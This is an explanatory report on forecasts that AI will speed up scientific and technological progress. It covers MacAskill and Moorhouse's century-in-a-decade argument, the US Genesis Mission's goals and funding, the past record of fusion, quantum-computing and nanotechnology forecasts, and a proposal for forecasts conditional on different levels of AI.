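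*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied researchers enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academics. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, a figure that includes predictions of even a small increase. The respondents had chosen to use ChatGPT, and all three authors have ties to OpenAI. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT, so much of the current help is with work done outside the laboratory.

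### A century in a decade

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could bring about a century's worth of technological progress in ten years or less.

One forecast of technological progress is based on the amount of thinking that goes into research. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. AI thinking grows far faster, by an estimated factor of roughly 25 a year, because companies buy more chips and find ways to run more AI on each one. This growth hardly affects the total while AI does little of the world's research. Once AI contributes about as much as people do, the total starts to grow at something like AI's rate, and technology is forecast to speed up with it.

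More researchers do not produce proportionally more progress, since the easier ideas tend to be found first and people duplicate each other's work. The argument can survive this, as a rough calculation shows. At 4% a year, research effort grows about 50-fold in a century. To fit the same progress into a decade, effort has to follow the same path ten times as fast, with ten times as many researchers at every stage, so it must end up about 500 times as large as it was at the start. If duplication is so bad that going ten times as fast takes a hundred times as many researchers, effort must grow 5,000-fold. At 25-fold a year, AI thinking would exceed the first figure in two years, when it would have grown 625-fold, and the second in three, when it would have grown more than 15,000-fold.

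MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that physical experiments would slow many fields, but argue that AI could design better experiments, replace some with simulations and direct many more people and robots. Fields that need little physical work would move fastest, and robots building more robots might later speed up the rest.

This is a good case for rapid progress on average if AI can do most of the thinking, but a much weaker one for any particular machine. A tenfold speedup in every field would cut SPARC's nine years of design and construction to 11 months, which would require much faster factories no matter how much thinking AI did. Technology as a whole could still advance a century in a decade if software and medicine moved fast enough, even if reactor steel needed three years of testing in a neutron beam.

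### Government targets

The Genesis Mission's official goal is to double the productivity and impact of US research and development within ten years, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory. That means growth of about 7% a year, which is much more modest than a century of progress in a decade. Michael Kratsios spoke of shortening discovery from years to days, which would be a speedup of several hundred times.

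In February 2026 the Department of Energy published 26 challenges for the Genesis Mission. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the think tank IFP, mentions one on delivering fusion energy faster. ANS's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) lists another, "Discovering Quantum Algorithms with AI". A third is about advanced manufacturing in general, not the molecular manufacturing Drexler proposed. The challenges have no deadlines beyond the ten-year aim, according to Briefly's *Trump's Genesis Mission sets 26 lofty AI science challenges*. IFP says Congress should require clarity about concrete goals.

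So far the programme has mostly reported how much work it has started. Its first year produced 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026) from more than 5,000 proposals (EconoTimes, *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*, 2026). In October the department announced another $159 million in awards and a separate effort to develop error-corrected quantum computers (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026). One year is too short to expect a result in fusion, but counting projects will not show whether research has become more productive. To show that, the government would need to choose a measure of productivity and record its value at the start of the programme.

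Money is also a problem here. Darío Gil, who directs the programme, has spent months asking Congress for more funding (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). He has also disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If those reports are right, some of what AI adds to research will come at the expense of other research.

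Governments set dates for hardware. Britain wants its STEP fusion plant running by 2040 and a quantum computer that can perform a trillion operations by 2035. The US defence research agency DARPA is testing whether any company can build a quantum computer by 2033 that is worth more than it costs to run. None of these targets depends on a particular level of AI.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Fusion forecasts and targets have a poor record. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a United Nations conference that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. A 1980 US law called for a demonstration plant around the turn of the century. In 2014 the defence company Lockheed Martin said it could build a prototype compact reactor in five years, but it has not produced one. The Fusion Industry Association's *2025 Global Fusion Industry Report* states that fusion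 is no longer "perennially deferred". That may be true, since magnets have improved and companies are building large machines, but fusion's supporters have had good reasons for optimism before.

Quantum computing forecasts have done somewhat better. In 2015 Mosca, who now co-writes the annual survey, gave a one-in-seven chance that a quantum computer would break 2,048-bit encryption by 2026 and a one-in-two chance by 2031. The first date has nearly passed without such a machine, which is consistent with his odds. But the experts in his survey now expect the chance to reach one in two between about 2035 and 2040, four to nine years later than his 2015 estimate. According to PostQuantum, the surveys of 2019 to 2021 gave higher odds for the mid-2030s than the latest one does. Companies have been more reliable about simpler goals. In 2020 IBM promised a chip with more than 1,000 qubits in 2023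 and delivered it that year, though adding qubits is easier than making them reliable.

In 1995 the magazine *Wired* asked five nanotechnology researchers when someone would build a molecular assembler. Their answers averaged 2011, which proved too early. Drexler said 2015. Richard Smalley gave the earliest date, 2000, but in 2001 he wrote that it would never happen.

Recent forecasts about AI have erred in the other direction, underestimating its progress. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). AI did so in September 2026. The same happened on a smaller scale in the spring survey, when forecasters predicted the length of software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Their median answers were between three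 and four hours, and a model from Anthropic passed three hours before the survey closed.

Engineers still have to build a tokamak after the calculations are finished, so fusion forecasts are not necessarily too slow as well.

### Separating AI from money and hardware

None of the surveys of fusion and quantum experts shows how much of their optimism is due to AI. Between 2023 and 2026, AI improved greatly, but investors also put billions into fusion, and quantum engineers demonstrated error correction that improves with code size. Any of these could change the average answer. They also affect one another, since enthusiasm about AI makes it easier to raise money for fusion plants to power data centres.

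Researchers could separate them by asking for several forecasts under different conditions. The US government's fusion planners did this for funding in 1976, when they set out five levels of spending. They expected a demonstration plant around 1990 at the highest level and none at the lowest. Actual spending later fell below the lowest level, so although the planners may have been wrong about 1990, they never promised a plant for the money they got.

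The evaluation group METR (2025) has tried something similar for AI, with a pilot survey that asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would follow under several hypothetical scenarios in which AI speeds up AI research. Eighteen people are too few to settle much, and the survey was about AI progress and its effects on society, not fusion or quantum chips. But the method would be easy to apply to those fields. Someone could ask fusion engineers when they expect fusion power on the grid if AI stays as it is today, and when if AI does all their design work from 2028, with the same budget in both cases. The difference between the two dates would be their estimate of how much time AI would save.
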